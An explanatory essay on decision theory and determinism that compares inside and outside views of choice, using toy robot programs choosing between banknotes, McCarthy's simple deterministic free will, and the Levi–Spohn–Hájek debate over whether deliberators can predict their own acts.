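# Describing a decision from outside and from inside the agent's uncertainty

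## The question, and a small program to test answers on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. An agent is anything that takes in a situation and settles on an action, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a chess program. The theory picks the best of the agent's available actions by some standard, so it assumes that the agent has more than one.

Determinism makes that assumption look odd. A system is deterministic if its state at one moment and its rules allow only one future. A deterministic agent will do one particular thing, yet people still say that it chose and that it could have done something else. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) has an imagined critic of thinking machines object that a machine "can't make choices, because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did".

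Philosophers have argued over the human version of this for centuries. Compatibilists, including Locke and Hume, hold that choice is compatible with determinism. One popular explanation is that an agent does not know what it will do before it decides, so several actions are still possible from its point of view. It is much less clear how an observer should describe the decision if they know what the agent will do and can read its workings line by line.

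### A robot and two banknotes

The small program below illustrates the difficulty. A program is a list of instructions for a computer, and its source code is the human-readable text of those instructions. This program controls a robot in front of a desk with a $5 note and a $10 note on it. The robot may take one of the notes.

```
1. notes   <- the notes on the desk
2. options <- "take n", for each n in notes
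3. for each option: result <- the money in hand after taking it
4. for each option: score  <- the number of dollars in its result
5. best    <- the option with the highest score
6. return best
```

An arrow means "store what is on the right under the name on the left". When the program returns an action, it outputs that action, which here moves the robot's arm.

A run is one execution of a program, and a trace is the written record of a run. With these two notes, line 1 stores $5 and $10. Line 2 stores "take $5" and "take $10". Line 3 gives $5 in hand for the first and $10 for the second, line 4 turns these into scores of 5 and 10, line 5 stores "take $10", and line 6 returns it. Nothing in the code is random, so every run on the same notes gives the same trace, whether or not physics as a whole is deterministic.

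The robot went through two candidates and returned the better one, and perhaps that is all choosing amounts to. Drescher (2009) takes this view in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagines a deterministic virtual world where a creature can step one way to some fruit or the other way off a cliff. The creature works out what would follow from each step and goes for the fruit. Drescher calls choice "a particular kind of computation". Objecting that the creature made no choice because the outcome was already fixed is like objecting that a computer never added up a list of numbers because the total was already fixed.

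That seems right, since something happened between line 1 and line 6 even though the result was fixed. But the ordinary notion of choice also requires that the robot could have taken the $5. Although "Take $5" appeared on line 2, no run of this code on these notes ends with it. Drescher relies heavily on what would be true if the agent acted otherwise, and he grants that he has no full theory of that "if".

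Part of the difficulty is the word "can". In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) accepts that in one sense determinism implies that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, but he sets that sense aside as irrelevant to decision theory. He illustrates the relevant sense by comparing falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. The person falling will hit the ground whatever they think about it, while the hiker turns left or right depending on what they believe and want. Decision theory needs no more freedom than the hiker has, and Schwarz points out that people in artificial intelligence routinely apply it to agents whose actions anyone could predict from their architecture and inputs. The robot is in the hiker's position, because it would take the $5 if line 4 were rewritten to score smaller notes higher. But a robot with a different line 4 is running a different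 program, and much of the dispute is about how far its behaviour bears on what *this* robot could have done.

A decision procedure is the process, in a program or a brain, that takes in a situation and returns an action. In this program, it is lines 1 to 6. An option is an action that the procedure, or someone describing it, treats as available. The procedure's options can differ from those an observer would list. If someone glued the $10 note to the desk, line 2 would still list "take $10", but an observer who knew about the glue would leave it out. Schwarz describes a similar case, in which an agent believes that her options are A and B when they are in fact A and C.

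An inside view of a decision describes it in terms of what the agent knows and does not know while deciding. The most important part is self-uncertainty, which means that the agent does not know which action it will take. An outside view describes the same decision as an observer would, in terms of the agent's structure, the steps it goes through and its place in the world.

### Worley's three demands

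On 2 April 2020, Gordon Seidoh Worley asked for an outside view in a LessWrong post titled *What is the subjective experience of free will for agents*. LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and artificial intelligence, was not an obvious place to reopen the matter, since according to its *Free Will* page, the site's readers generally consider the problem "fully and completely dissolved".

Worley came to the question while building a model of human values. The model followed the common practice of inferring what people value from what they do, which treats values as coming before decisions. A commenter noticed that it relied on the idea that the person "could have done something else". But Worley also believed that the world, as any one person experiences it, could not have turned out any other way. If so, it was hard to see what there was for the person to decide.

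Someone pointed Worley to Yudkowsky's essay. Worley thought it was a great post but stopped too soon, because it explained what a decision algorithm is like from the inside but not how to describe a decision "from outside the subjective uncertainty of being the agent". Worley also hoped for a way to talk about an agent's degrees of freedom after the decision, when the agent's ignorance can no longer explain them.

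Two commenters found this puzzling. One saw no deep problem in understanding decision algorithms from outside, calling it "the normal case", and gave the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. The other asked whether Worley wanted to know how Omega would describe a decision. Omega is a being in decision theory puzzles that predicts people almost without error. The commenter compared its description to watching the execution of an open-source program, whose code is public. If the program uses steepest descent, which always moves in the direction of steepest fall, an observer who knows the landscape can see every step, "including picking one of several possible paths".

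Essentially yes, Worley answered, but the description had to meet three demands:

1. No appeal to subjective experience. The account must explain what a decision is without constantly going back to what deciding is like for the agent.
2. No knowing the output before the run. The observer does not know what the program will do until the program has done it. Worley's shorthand was "no hypercomputation", meaning no computing power beyond that of any possible ordinary computer.
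3. No reliance on an observer's uncertainty. The account must not depend on constantly modelling what Omega, or whoever is watching, is unsure of.

Worley's motive was partly irritation at having to specify what somebody knew at a particular time before the word "decision" made sense. Worley acknowledged that avoiding this might be "too much to ask."

Worley objects to *constant* appeals to experience, so an account that mentioned experience once, say to explain why people care about the subject, might still pass. The second demand also needs some interpretation, since anyone can foresee the $10 by carrying out the six lines above in their head, which is itself a run of the program. Worley presumably means to rule out an observer who gets the answer without carrying out the steps.

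The second and third demands are consistent, although one requires the observer to be ignorant and the other forbids making that ignorance part of the definition. A spectator at a chess match does not know the player's next move, but nobody would say that the player's choosing consists in the spectator's ignorance.

A trace of the robot's run seems to satisfy all three demands. It contains no reference to experience, an observer can write it down during the run, and it doesn't depend on what the observer knew beforehand. But it records only things that happened, each of which had to happen given the one before. The remark about "several possible paths" reuses "possible", the word Worley was asking about. It doesn't explain what makes "take $5" a possible path, when it might be just a few characters in the robot's memory.

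Another commenter in the thread gave up on the outside view altogether and held that there are no objective decisions, "only our perception of them". Worley settled on something close to this in a later comment: for an outside observer, decisions are "resolutions of uncertainty" about what some part of the world will do, when the observer models that part as an agent. This breaks the third demand. If two people watch the robot, a visitor who has never seen the code learns something when the arm closes on the $10 note, while a programmer who worked through the six lines that morning learns nothing. On Worley's definition, only the visitor has witnessed a decision, though both watched the same arm. Worley liked the definition because it allowed the model of values to do without decisions. It may be good enough for that, but in adopting it Worley backed away from the original question.

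### A second robot that looks the answer up

Now put a second robot at a second desk, with the same two notes and a different program.

```
1. notes <- the notes on the desk
2. row   <- the row for these notes in the stored table
3. return the action in row
```

The row for a $5 note and a $10 note contains "take $10", so this program takes the $10 every time, as the first one does. It does this without listing options, predicting anything or scoring anything.

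A table of 21 rows is enough to match the first program on every pair of different US banknotes, because the notes come in seven denominations, from $1 to $100. Someone who only laid pairs of notes on the desks and watched the arms could never tell which robot was which. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (Taylor, 2020) uses the word "policy" for a function from what an agent has observed to what it does. The robots share a policy but differ in the source code that implements it.

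If we judge decisions only by behaviour, we must therefore say either that both robots chose the $10 or that neither did. Most people will object to that, since only the first robot weighed the $5 note against the $10 note.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought the difference decisive. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he observes that the usual tic-tac-toe program considers its possible moves, but that the game is small enough for a program to behave the same way by looking up each position in a table. Ken Thompson had built such tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy grants a simple kind of free will to programs that consider moves but not to those that look them up, so for him it depends on a system's structure as well as its behaviour.

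His theory divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. The first computes the possible actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the consequences it ranks higher. For two actions a1 and a2 in a situation s, he writes the second part as a rule:

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), and otherwise a2.

Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the actor does a in s. Result gives one branch for each action but doesn't determine which action occurs. Adding Choose, which selects a branch, makes the whole theory deterministic. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" would have $2 million on one branch and $1 million on the other. He prefers more money, so he takes the first. The first robot chooses the same way, with smaller sums. Lines 2 and 3 of its program supply the branches, and lines 4 and 5 choose between them.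 A machine with only one possible future can therefore contain a list of two outcomes, because the entries are rough descriptions stored in the machine, not whole alternative worlds.

A commenter on Anna Salamon's *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009) distinguished agents from other things in much the same way. The commenter defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and then returns the one that best satisfies its preferences. To find out whether something is an agent, "you need to look at its internal dynamics", and a planet is not an agent because nothing in it amounts to evaluating alternatives.

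The second robot can also be said to make decisions, in a narrow sense. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make*, distinguishes this sense, which is just selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes the investigation and evaluation leading up to the selection. Someone who picks any card during a card trick decides in the narrow sense. A checkers player who weighs various moves decides in the broad sense, and so, Moor argues, did Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards with a formula. Of the two robots, only the first decides in the broad sense. Moor also argues that deciding doesn't have to be conscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something else. If he is right, the first demand might be possible to meet.

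The disagreement between Moor and McCarthy over the second robot is only partly about words. For the first robot, the claim "it could have taken the $5" can refer to an entry in memory with a score of 5 beside it. The second robot has no such entry, so anyone who makes the same claim about it has to find the alternative somewhere else.

Behaviour can still be evidence about structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to send a prize bouncing down past six baffles, each of which can be set to deflect it towards the ape or towards a rival, giving 64 settings. If an ape that had trained on 32 of them handled the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was following the bounces in its head, since a memorised list of the first 32 would not help. A similar test would show that the second robot relies on a table. If someone laid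 down an old $500 note, for which nobody wrote a row, the robot would have nothing to return, while the first program would run as before. But the test works only where the table has gaps, and for a game this small somebody can always fill them.

Ignorance of the outcome does not distinguish the two programs either. The second robot has not retrieved the answer until its second line has run, so "not yet knowing what it will do" describes both robots if it means only that the procedure has not yet produced its result. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces the feeling of freedom to that ignorance combined with a planning algorithm that labels its options as reachable, and only the first robot has anything like such a label.

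## The inside view: deciding without knowing what one will do

Yudkowsky's account of "could" starts from a simple planning program. The program has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and it collects the states it finds a way to get to from the start. *Possibility and Could-ness* calls these states "reachable". If the program starts in San Jose, and one road leads from there to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds both cities to the collection. The search succeeds once the collection includes the goal.

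A planner's actions are labeled reachable from the start. If the planner has a rule that thrown rocks break windows, it can label a broken window as reachable only because throwing the rock already has that label. Without some actions to start from, it would have nothing to search.

Yudkowsky thinks that human brains plan in roughly this way, and that from the inside, the label on an action feels like being able to do it. He thinks the labels are compatible with determinism because they belong to the planner's picture of the world. They seem to contradict it because people take determinism to mean that every action but one is impossible. Similarly, if there are three apples on a table, no arrangement of matter there corresponds to the claim that there could have been four. He takes "I could do it" to mean "I could do it if I wanted to". In this sense, a man who doesn't want to die could jump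 off a cliff, because jumping is one of the actions available to his brain when it plans. It is also physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain will never select that action.

The man on the cliff has no doubt about what he will do, but "he could jump" is still true of him, so the label doesn't require ignorance. He lacks the feeling of freedom, at least according to *The Ultimate Source*, where Yudkowsky says that he can fail to feel free in a jail cell, or when a decision is so one-sided that he never noticed any uncertainty about it. People can also be uncertain about their own future without the label applying. "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses such uncertainty, but nobody means by it that a heart attack is one of their options.

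An observer can find the label regardless of what they know about the outcome, as with the "take $5" in the first robot's memory. This half of Yudkowsky's account might therefore meet Worley's demands, although a label can be wrong, as it was for the glued $10 note.

The agent's ignorance is harder to describe from outside. Yudkowsky holds that nobody can decide without first not knowing what they will decide, and Taylor goes further by making the alternatives relative to what the agent does not know. Whether an observer could find uncertainty in a program's memory is a separate question. For people, the obvious way to describe it is with a probability. Somebody who has not decided between the two notes might be 70% sure of taking the $10. But several philosophers deny that a person can properly have any such probability while making the choice. If they are right, uncertainty about one's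 own choice is quite unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather.

### Betting on one's own act

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people choosing among options are uncertain whether they will take any given one. The strong thesis is that they do not assign the options any probabilities at all.

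The weak thesis sounds like common sense, but the strong thesis needs an argument. The best-known arguments for it, by Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, are about bets. Suppose that someone would pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and would sell it for $45 or more. Their betting rate for rain is 45/100, and on a common view their probability for rain is therefore 45%. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace this way of measuring belief to Frank Ramsey, who wanted to define degrees of belief by how far people are prepared to act on them.

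Now put a person, Ann, at the robot's desk. She cares only about money, so without any bets she would rather have the $10 note than the $5 note. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, goes like this:

1. If Ann has a probability for taking the $5, she has a betting rate for it. She will buy a ticket on that act if the price is a small enough fraction of the prize, and refuse if the fraction is too large.
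2. A ticket on her own act changes what the act is worth to her, because if she performs it she also gets the prize minus the price.
3. She will therefore buy whenever this gain is enough to make the act her best option, and refuse whenever it is not, whatever fraction of the prize the price is.
4. So she has no betting rate for taking the $5, and hence no probability for it.

Suppose a ticket costs $12 and pays $18 if she takes the $5. The ticket would gain her $6, making the $5 option worth $11, more than the $10 alternative. She buys the ticket and takes the $5. Another ticket costs $4 and pays $6 on the same condition. It would gain her only $2, making the $5 option worth $7, so she refuses it. Both tickets cost two-thirds of their prize, but she buys only the first, so no betting rate fits her behaviour.

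Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gets to the strong thesis by another route. He assumes that Ann chooses the note and the ticket together, which gives her four options. If the ticket pays $6 when she takes the $10, this is what she ends up with at three different prices:

| What Ann does | Ticket costs $4 | Ticket costs $6 | Ticket costs $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket, takes the $10 | $12 | $10 | $9 |
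| Buys the ticket, takes the $5 | $1 | −$1 | −$2 |
| Refuses the ticket, takes the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Refuses the ticket, takes the $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

If the ticket costs less than $6, her best option is to buy it and take the $10. At exactly $6 she loses nothing by doing so, and above $6 she refuses to buy. The most she will pay is therefore $6, the whole prize, so her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the $10.

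Levi then applies the weak thesis. If Ann is certain that she won't take the $5, taking it is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning would remove all the worse options from every choice that has a best one, leaving the rules of rational choice nothing to exclude. Levi finds this intolerable and avoids it by denying that Ann has a probability for her own act.

### Objections to the premises

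Rabinowicz objects to treating the note and the ticket as a package. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, Ann may be happy to buy the $6 ticket and take the $10, yet not want the ticket on its own. If there is any chance that she will take the $5, it is foolish to pay $6 for a ticket that returns at most $6. He thinks only the price she would pay for the ticket on its own could reveal a probability.

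Levi answers that this doubt has no place in the example. Buying the ticket and taking the $10 is a single option, and to count it as an option, Ann must be sure that she will carry it out if she chooses it. If she considers the ticket on its own, she is treating her own act as something outside her control, like rain. Levi allows her to assign the act a probability in that case, because she is no longer deliberating about it.

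He seems to be right about the table, but if so, it shows little about belief, because its figures come from adding and subtracting dollars and involve no probabilities. Liu and Price point out that a bet on one's own act adds a fixed amount to the value of doing it. Ann's response to the ticket can therefore reveal her preferences, but not how likely she thinks she is to do anything. This could mean that she has no such probability, or that bets are a bad way to look for it.

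Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), draws the second conclusion and rejects the premise that probabilities are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a million dollars riding on it, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself awake and panicking at five in the morning. The bet interferes with the probability it was supposed to measure, yet he had that probability before anyone offered the bet. Rabinowicz also rejects this premise. He concedes that people have no betting rates for the options they are deliberating about, but denies that they therefore have no probabilities for them.

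Rabinowicz describes a bet that might reveal the probability an agent assigns to her own choice. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that she will take the $10. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $1 if she does, priced at 80 cents, and asks her to commit to buying or selling it, whichever the bookmaker requires. As long as she has no idea which it will be, the deal gives her no extra reason to take either note. She expects to break even on both sides at 80 cents, but to lose on one side at any other price, so if she judges the deal by its worse side she will accept only at 80 cents. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant about what the other party will demand, and that she should decline by other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own.

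Hájek also attacks the step from "Ann is certain that she won't take the $5" to "the $5 is not an option for her". A diner who is certain of ordering the red wine is still able to order the white. A rational person also doesn't have to be certain of choosing rationally, since they may have evidence of past lapses. Even someone certain of picking the best option might not yet know which one it is. Suppose Ann had to choose between an envelope containing 17 × 23 dollars and one containing 19 × 21 dollars. She could be sure of taking the larger sum without knowing which envelope held it until she did the multiplication ($391 against $399). Levi's argument is strongest when the agent has nothing left to figure out, but then there is hardly any deliberation for the prediction to interfere with.

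### Whether the probability would be any use

Levi's conclusion is milder than his slogan suggests. He grants that Ann could have a probability for her own act without contradicting herself, but objects that it would be useless to her in calculating the value of her options. Spohn makes a similar argument without mentioning bets. He says that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so a theory of choice has no reason to give them probabilities for their acts.

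Rabinowicz replies that even if the probability is useless, it need not be harmful. Ann may have known yesterday, from long experience, that she nearly always takes the larger note. Sitting down at the desk gives her no evidence against this, so it is unclear why she should stop believing it. He also thinks the probability can be useful, because it can save her from spending time on options she is very unlikely to take, and in some puzzles it affects the choice itself.

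In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man must stay in his city or flee to another one, and believes that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting in the city he will choose. If the prediction is 90% reliable whichever city he chooses, and he is 80% likely to flee, the probability that Death is waiting in the other city is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, which gives him a good reason to stay. But as he leans towards staying, Death becomes more likely to be waiting in his own city, and he has a reason to flee. It is hard to describe his predicament without giving him a probability for his own act. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn answers that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating, so examples like this are irrelevant.

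Hájek gives examples of theories that do describe the process. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, a person starts with probabilities for their options, works out which options look better than their current mix of inclinations, and raises the probabilities of those. They repeat this until one option has nearly all the probability. On this model, deliberation consists largely of revising the probabilities that Levi and Spohn want to do without.

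James Joyce, another critic of the strong thesis, agrees with Spohn on one important point. Liu and Price quote him as saying that reasoning from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always fallacious. But he thinks people do have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), which deals with puzzles about agents whose choices have already been predicted, Joyce argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the act that the agent can create the evidence for them. Ann can make it true that she will take the $10 by deciding to take it, so she is free to believe either that she will or that she won't.

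### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that the remaining disagreement between Joyce and Levi is mostly terminological. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey and Levi keep intentions separate from beliefs. Both sides agree that the agent has some attitude about what she will do, that this attitude comes in degrees, and that she shouldn't treat it as a reason for acting that way.

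In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) extend the diagnosis to "credence" (a person's own probability for something), "agent" and "deliberation". They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She learned something relevant over lunch and is now thinking it over. A constable who reported that she is still 75% confident would mislead his superior. She may still remember the old figure, and one can call it her credence, but she no longer relies on it. Such gaps are common when people take time to revise their beliefs, so Liu and Price do not think it strange that deliberation produces one.

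Liu and Price also believe that the strong thesis has a core that does not depend on terminology. If someone asks Ann whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her mind for a belief about rain. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to the question about the weather. Liu and Price argue that the same thing happens with actions. When the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, he considers whether to have it. If she then asks whether he *expects* to order toast, he has nothing new to consider, so she is in effect repeating her first question. His phone might have a forecast based on his previous breakfasts, but the phone isn't responsible for his order, so on their understanding of "agent" it isn't part of the agent who is deciding.

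This account fits the disagreement between Joyce and Levi well. It is less convincing against Hájek, who says that a person can have a credence without attending to it. Even if the guest isn't thinking about his previous breakfasts while he considers the toast, he may still believe what they indicate.

### Being certain and still having to decide

Liu and Price's argument belongs to a tradition, going back to Kant, in which a person can look at their own future from two standpoints. They can predict what they will do from one and decide it from the other, but they can't do both at once. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, proposes replacing the standpoints with two questions. Evidence about my opponent's strength bears on whether I will lose a match, while reasons for losing, such as saving my energy, bear on whether *to* lose it. A person can keep both answers in mind, and one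 can influence the other. For example, a player might decide to throw a match because she predicts that she will lose it anyway.

Hieronymi agrees that a prediction can never replace a decision. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime by controlling your thoughts. You believe them, so you predict the walk. You still won't walk intentionally until you decide to, and you will decide for reasons in favour of walking, not because you have evidence that you will walk.

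But she denies that the prediction interferes with deciding. In one of her examples, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgement completely and admit that you know you will. But you haven't made this momentous decision, because you do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. If the weak thesis were right, you would have to suspend your confidence to decide. Hieronymi thinks this is backwards, and that as the reasons became clearer, you would grow more confident that your friend knew you well.

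A defender of the weak thesis could reply that someone who still finds the decision hard is not completely certain. That may be so, but the example also counts against the strong thesis, even without certainty. If your friend's word makes you 95% confident that you will choose a particular option, and you stay that confident while you think it over, you have a probability for an option you are deliberating about.

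She thinks people have believed otherwise because "open" has two meanings. To make a decision, you must regard the future as open in the sense that it depends on what you decide, but you don't have to regard it as uncertain. Someone whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever they do, faces an uncertain future but can't decide whether the illness develops. The future parent in her example is certain and still has a great deal to decide.

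If she is right, Yudkowsky's claim that we decide by way of not knowing what we will decide needs a small but important correction. The future parent knows what they will decide, on the friend's authority, but has not yet decided, because the parent's own weighing of the reasons has not yet produced a result. An observer could describe this unfinished weighing without mentioning anyone's ignorance.

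### What an observer can predict

Both sides of the dispute accept that other people can assign probabilities to Ann's act. Suppose Ben has watched a hundred people like her sit down at the desk, and 98 of them took the $10. He can reasonably pay up to 98 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ann takes the $10 too. His ticket does not change what either note is worth to her, so the price he will pay measures what he believes. Ann could have bought the same ticket last week on the same evidence, as long as she forgot about the ticket before choosing. Levi himself allows people to predict their own future choices as they predict other people's. The strong thesis therefore applies only to Ann while she is deliberating.

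Hájek finds this odd, because Ann can have all of Ben's evidence and more, including any slight inclination she notices in herself. He imagines someone who studies an unnamed agent's options, wants and habits, works out how likely each choice is, and then discovers that he is the agent. Hájek thinks it would be strange if the person's probabilities vanished at that moment. Liu and Price reply that the person can now find out what the agent will do by deciding, and that while deciding he can't also rely on the evidence.

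Even if they are right, Ann's act need not be random, and something may already have settled it. Ben's 98% could in principle rise to 100% if he learned enough about how she works, though perhaps not if he told her his forecast, since she might then defy it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses limits of this kind. Ann would still weigh one note against the other if Ben were certain, so an act can be a decision even if somebody else knows in advance what it will be.

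We cannot define a decision as an event to which observers can assign a probability and the agent cannot. Hájek and Hieronymi would object that the agent can assign one. But the definition fails even if Levi is right that she can't, because he assumes from the start that Ann has two options. The table listed taking the $10 and taking the $5 as acts under her control before anyone worked out what she would pay for a ticket. If the ticket had been on whether she would sneeze, and she had no control over that, her price would have measured her belief in the usual way. She lacks a betting rate for taking the $10 *because* taking it is up to her, so the missing rate cannot explain what makes it up to her. Ben's probability can't explain it either, just as a visitor's ignorance of the code could not make the first robot's act a decision. If anything about Ann made the $5 an option, an observer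 would have to look for it in what happened between her seeing the notes and reaching for one.

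## A decision as a step in a program's run

McCarthy's two-part theory of choice, which he calls simple deterministic free will, takes a third-person point of view, in which what matters is whether a mechanism in the agent compares the results of possible actions. The agent does not need to know that it has a choice or be able to talk about it. McCarthy thinks humans feel they have free will because they can observe this process in themselves, but he treats this self-observation as an additional ability, which chess programs lack.

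### Two formulas and greedy John

McCarthy writes his theory in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In the full calculus, the function Result applies to events of any kind as well as actions, and does not specify which of them happens.

To describe what does happen, McCarthy adds Occurs(e, s), which means that event e happens in situation s. He had proposed it in *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus*, which treats actions as a special case of events. If Next(s) is the situation that actually comes after s, then:

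Occurs(e, s) → Next(s) = Result(e, s)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". Does(actor, a) is the event of the actor performing action a. The formula for what an agent does when it has two actions to choose from is:

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

In words, the actor does whatever Choose picks out by comparing the two results.

To derive greedy John's action, call his situation S0, and let action A1 lead to S1, with $2 million, and A2 to S2, with $1 million:

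1. John has more money in S1 than in S2, so Prefers(John, S1, S2).
2. S1 is the result of A1 and S2 is the result of A2, so Choose(John, A1, A2, S0) = A1.
3. Therefore Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0).
4. Therefore Next(S0) = S1.

S2 never happens, but the proof depends on the line about John's wealth in S2. If we delete that line, we can no longer derive a preference, so we can't derive what he does. The deterministic theory must therefore include both branches for us to derive which one happens. Drescher makes a similar point in his 2009 talk, where a virtual creature stays on a cliff because it reasons about what would happen if it stepped off.

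The proof also assumes that A1 and A2 are the only actions available, which McCarthy leaves out for simplicity. If John could also do something worth $3 million, we could no longer infer what he does by the same reasoning.

A theory can also branch because the person using it doesn't know enough. In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) describes several ways of predicting a chess program's move. Superhuman Martians could follow the electronics. Someone with less computing power could run the same program on another computer. A human chess player might rule out the disastrous moves but be unable to say which of two others the program will make, so the player's model branches. But the program's own list of moves is in its memory, where even the Martians would find it. McCarthy's criterion needs only that list, so it meets Worley's demand that the account not rely on an observer's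 uncertainty.

### Finding the comparison in a trace

Here is the first robot's run again, matched with McCarthy's formulas.

| Line | What the line stores or returns | Counterpart in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $10 | the situation, s |
| 2 | "take $5", "take $10" | the actions, a1 and a2 |
| 3 | $5 in hand, $10 in hand | Result, for each action |
| 4 | 5, 10 | what Prefers depends on |
| 5 | "take $10" | Choose |
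| 6 | "take $10" | Occurs |

The second robot's trace has no counterpart to a1 and a2, or to Result.

A trace that lists scored options does not by itself show that the program used the scores. A decoy program could carry out lines 1 to 4, ignore the scores, and look up its answer in the second robot's table. Its trace would contain both options, both scores and the right action, even though the scores made no difference. If an observer changed the stored score of the $5 note from 5 to 15 just before the selection, the first robot would take the $5, but the decoy would still take the $10. McCarthy's formula for Choose already requires the choice to depend on preference in this way, but the trace of one run can't show that dependence. The observer has to look at the code or try a second run with something changed. The account of a decision therefore has to include a claim about what the program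 would have done if the scores had been different, in addition to the trace.

Whether the program makes a choice also depends on the run. If only the $10 note is on the desk, line 2 stores one option and line 5 selects it without comparing it with anything.

Many programs discard some options before comparing the rest, so their traces contain more than one list of options. McCarthy links this to an ambiguity in the ordinary use of "can". When people decide what to do, they often drop the actions with obviously bad consequences and count only the others as things they can do. If asked about an action they dropped, they may reply that they could do it but "really can't". An observer should therefore say which list they mean by "the options".

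McCarthy's board games show why programs use options. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each of which is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, few enough for a table to cover. Chess has far too many positions for that. Thompson's tables covered only endings, and when McCarthy wrote, every program for the full game looked ahead. He conjectured that successful chess programs would have to look ahead, and remarked that quantities make a philosophical difference elsewhere too.

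### A* and steepest descent

The commenters who answered Worley offered A* and steepest descent as examples of algorithms that an outsider can follow, but only A* compares alternatives.

A* keeps a list of the routes it has begun. Each route's total is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. A* repeatedly takes the route with the lowest total and extends it along every road that leads on from its end. It stops when the route with the lowest total has reached the destination. If the estimates are never too high, that route is a shortest one.

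Suppose the program is planning a walk from home to the station. From home, roads lead to a bridge (2 km), a park (4 km) and a lake (6 km). The walk to the station is another 7 km from the bridge and another 4 km from the park. The program estimates the remaining distance as the straight-line distance to the station, which is 5 km from the bridge, 4 km from the park and 5 km from the lake.

| Step | Place it extends the route from | Totals on the list afterwards |
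|---|---|---|
| 1 | home | bridge 2 + 5 = 7; park 4 + 4 = 8; lake 6 + 5 = 11 |
| 2 | bridge | park 8; station via bridge 9 + 0 = 9; lake 11 |
| 3 | park | station via park 8 + 0 = 8; station via bridge 9; lake 11 |

A finished route, the 8 km walk through the park, now has the lowest total, so the program returns it. The 9 km walk over the bridge is still in its memory with a worse score, so the program has clearly compared alternatives.

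As it runs, the program also chooses which route to extend next. It extended the bridge route first but never recommended walking that way. An observer should distinguish these internal choices from the choice of a walk. The program never determines the length of the road from the lake to the station, because even the optimistic total of 11 km exceeds 8 km. McCarthy's theory allows for this, since he holds that the results an agent computes are only approximate situations.

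A program using steepest descent searches for the lowest point of a surface. Suppose the height at the point (x, y) is x² + 2y², and the program starts at (3, 1), where the height is 11. It calculates the slope as 2x = 6 along x and 4y = 4 along y. It then moves downhill by a fixed fraction of these numbers, say a tenth, to (2.4, 0.6), where the height is 6.48.

The program moved without calculating the height anywhere else or comparing directions. It didn't need to, because a theorem of calculus guarantees that this formula gives the direction of steepest fall. The trace contains only one path, although the commenter mentioned several possible ones.

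Suppose the program were changed slightly to compare four possible moves, each one unit in a different direction. It calculates a height of 6 at (2, 1), 18 at (4, 1), 9 at (3, 0) and 17 at (3, 2), and moves to (2, 1), the lowest of the four. Both this program and the original go downhill, but only this one scores candidate moves.

### Choice machines and rule-followers

Drescher distinguishes choice machines, which choose actions by their predicted results, from situation-action machines, which map situations straight to actions. In the Reason interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares a situation-action machine to a person who keeps a list of rules in their wallet, checks it when an important decision comes up, and follows whichever rule applies without knowing why. A choice machine works out what would happen under each option and chooses by how much it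 values the outcomes. Dennett considers the choice machine much freer, although both are machines.

The second robot is a pure situation-action machine, because each pair of notes has exactly one row. In other machines, a situation can match more than one rule. In *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, Marvin Minsky suggests that a machine could rank its rules by priority, use the one that worked most recently, or pick at random. For example, a robot might have the rules "if there is a $10 note, take it" and "if there is a $5 note, take it", with a higher priority for the $10 rule. When both notes are on the desk, both rules match, and the robot takes the $10 note. Its trace contains two candidate actions and a comparison, but no predicted results.

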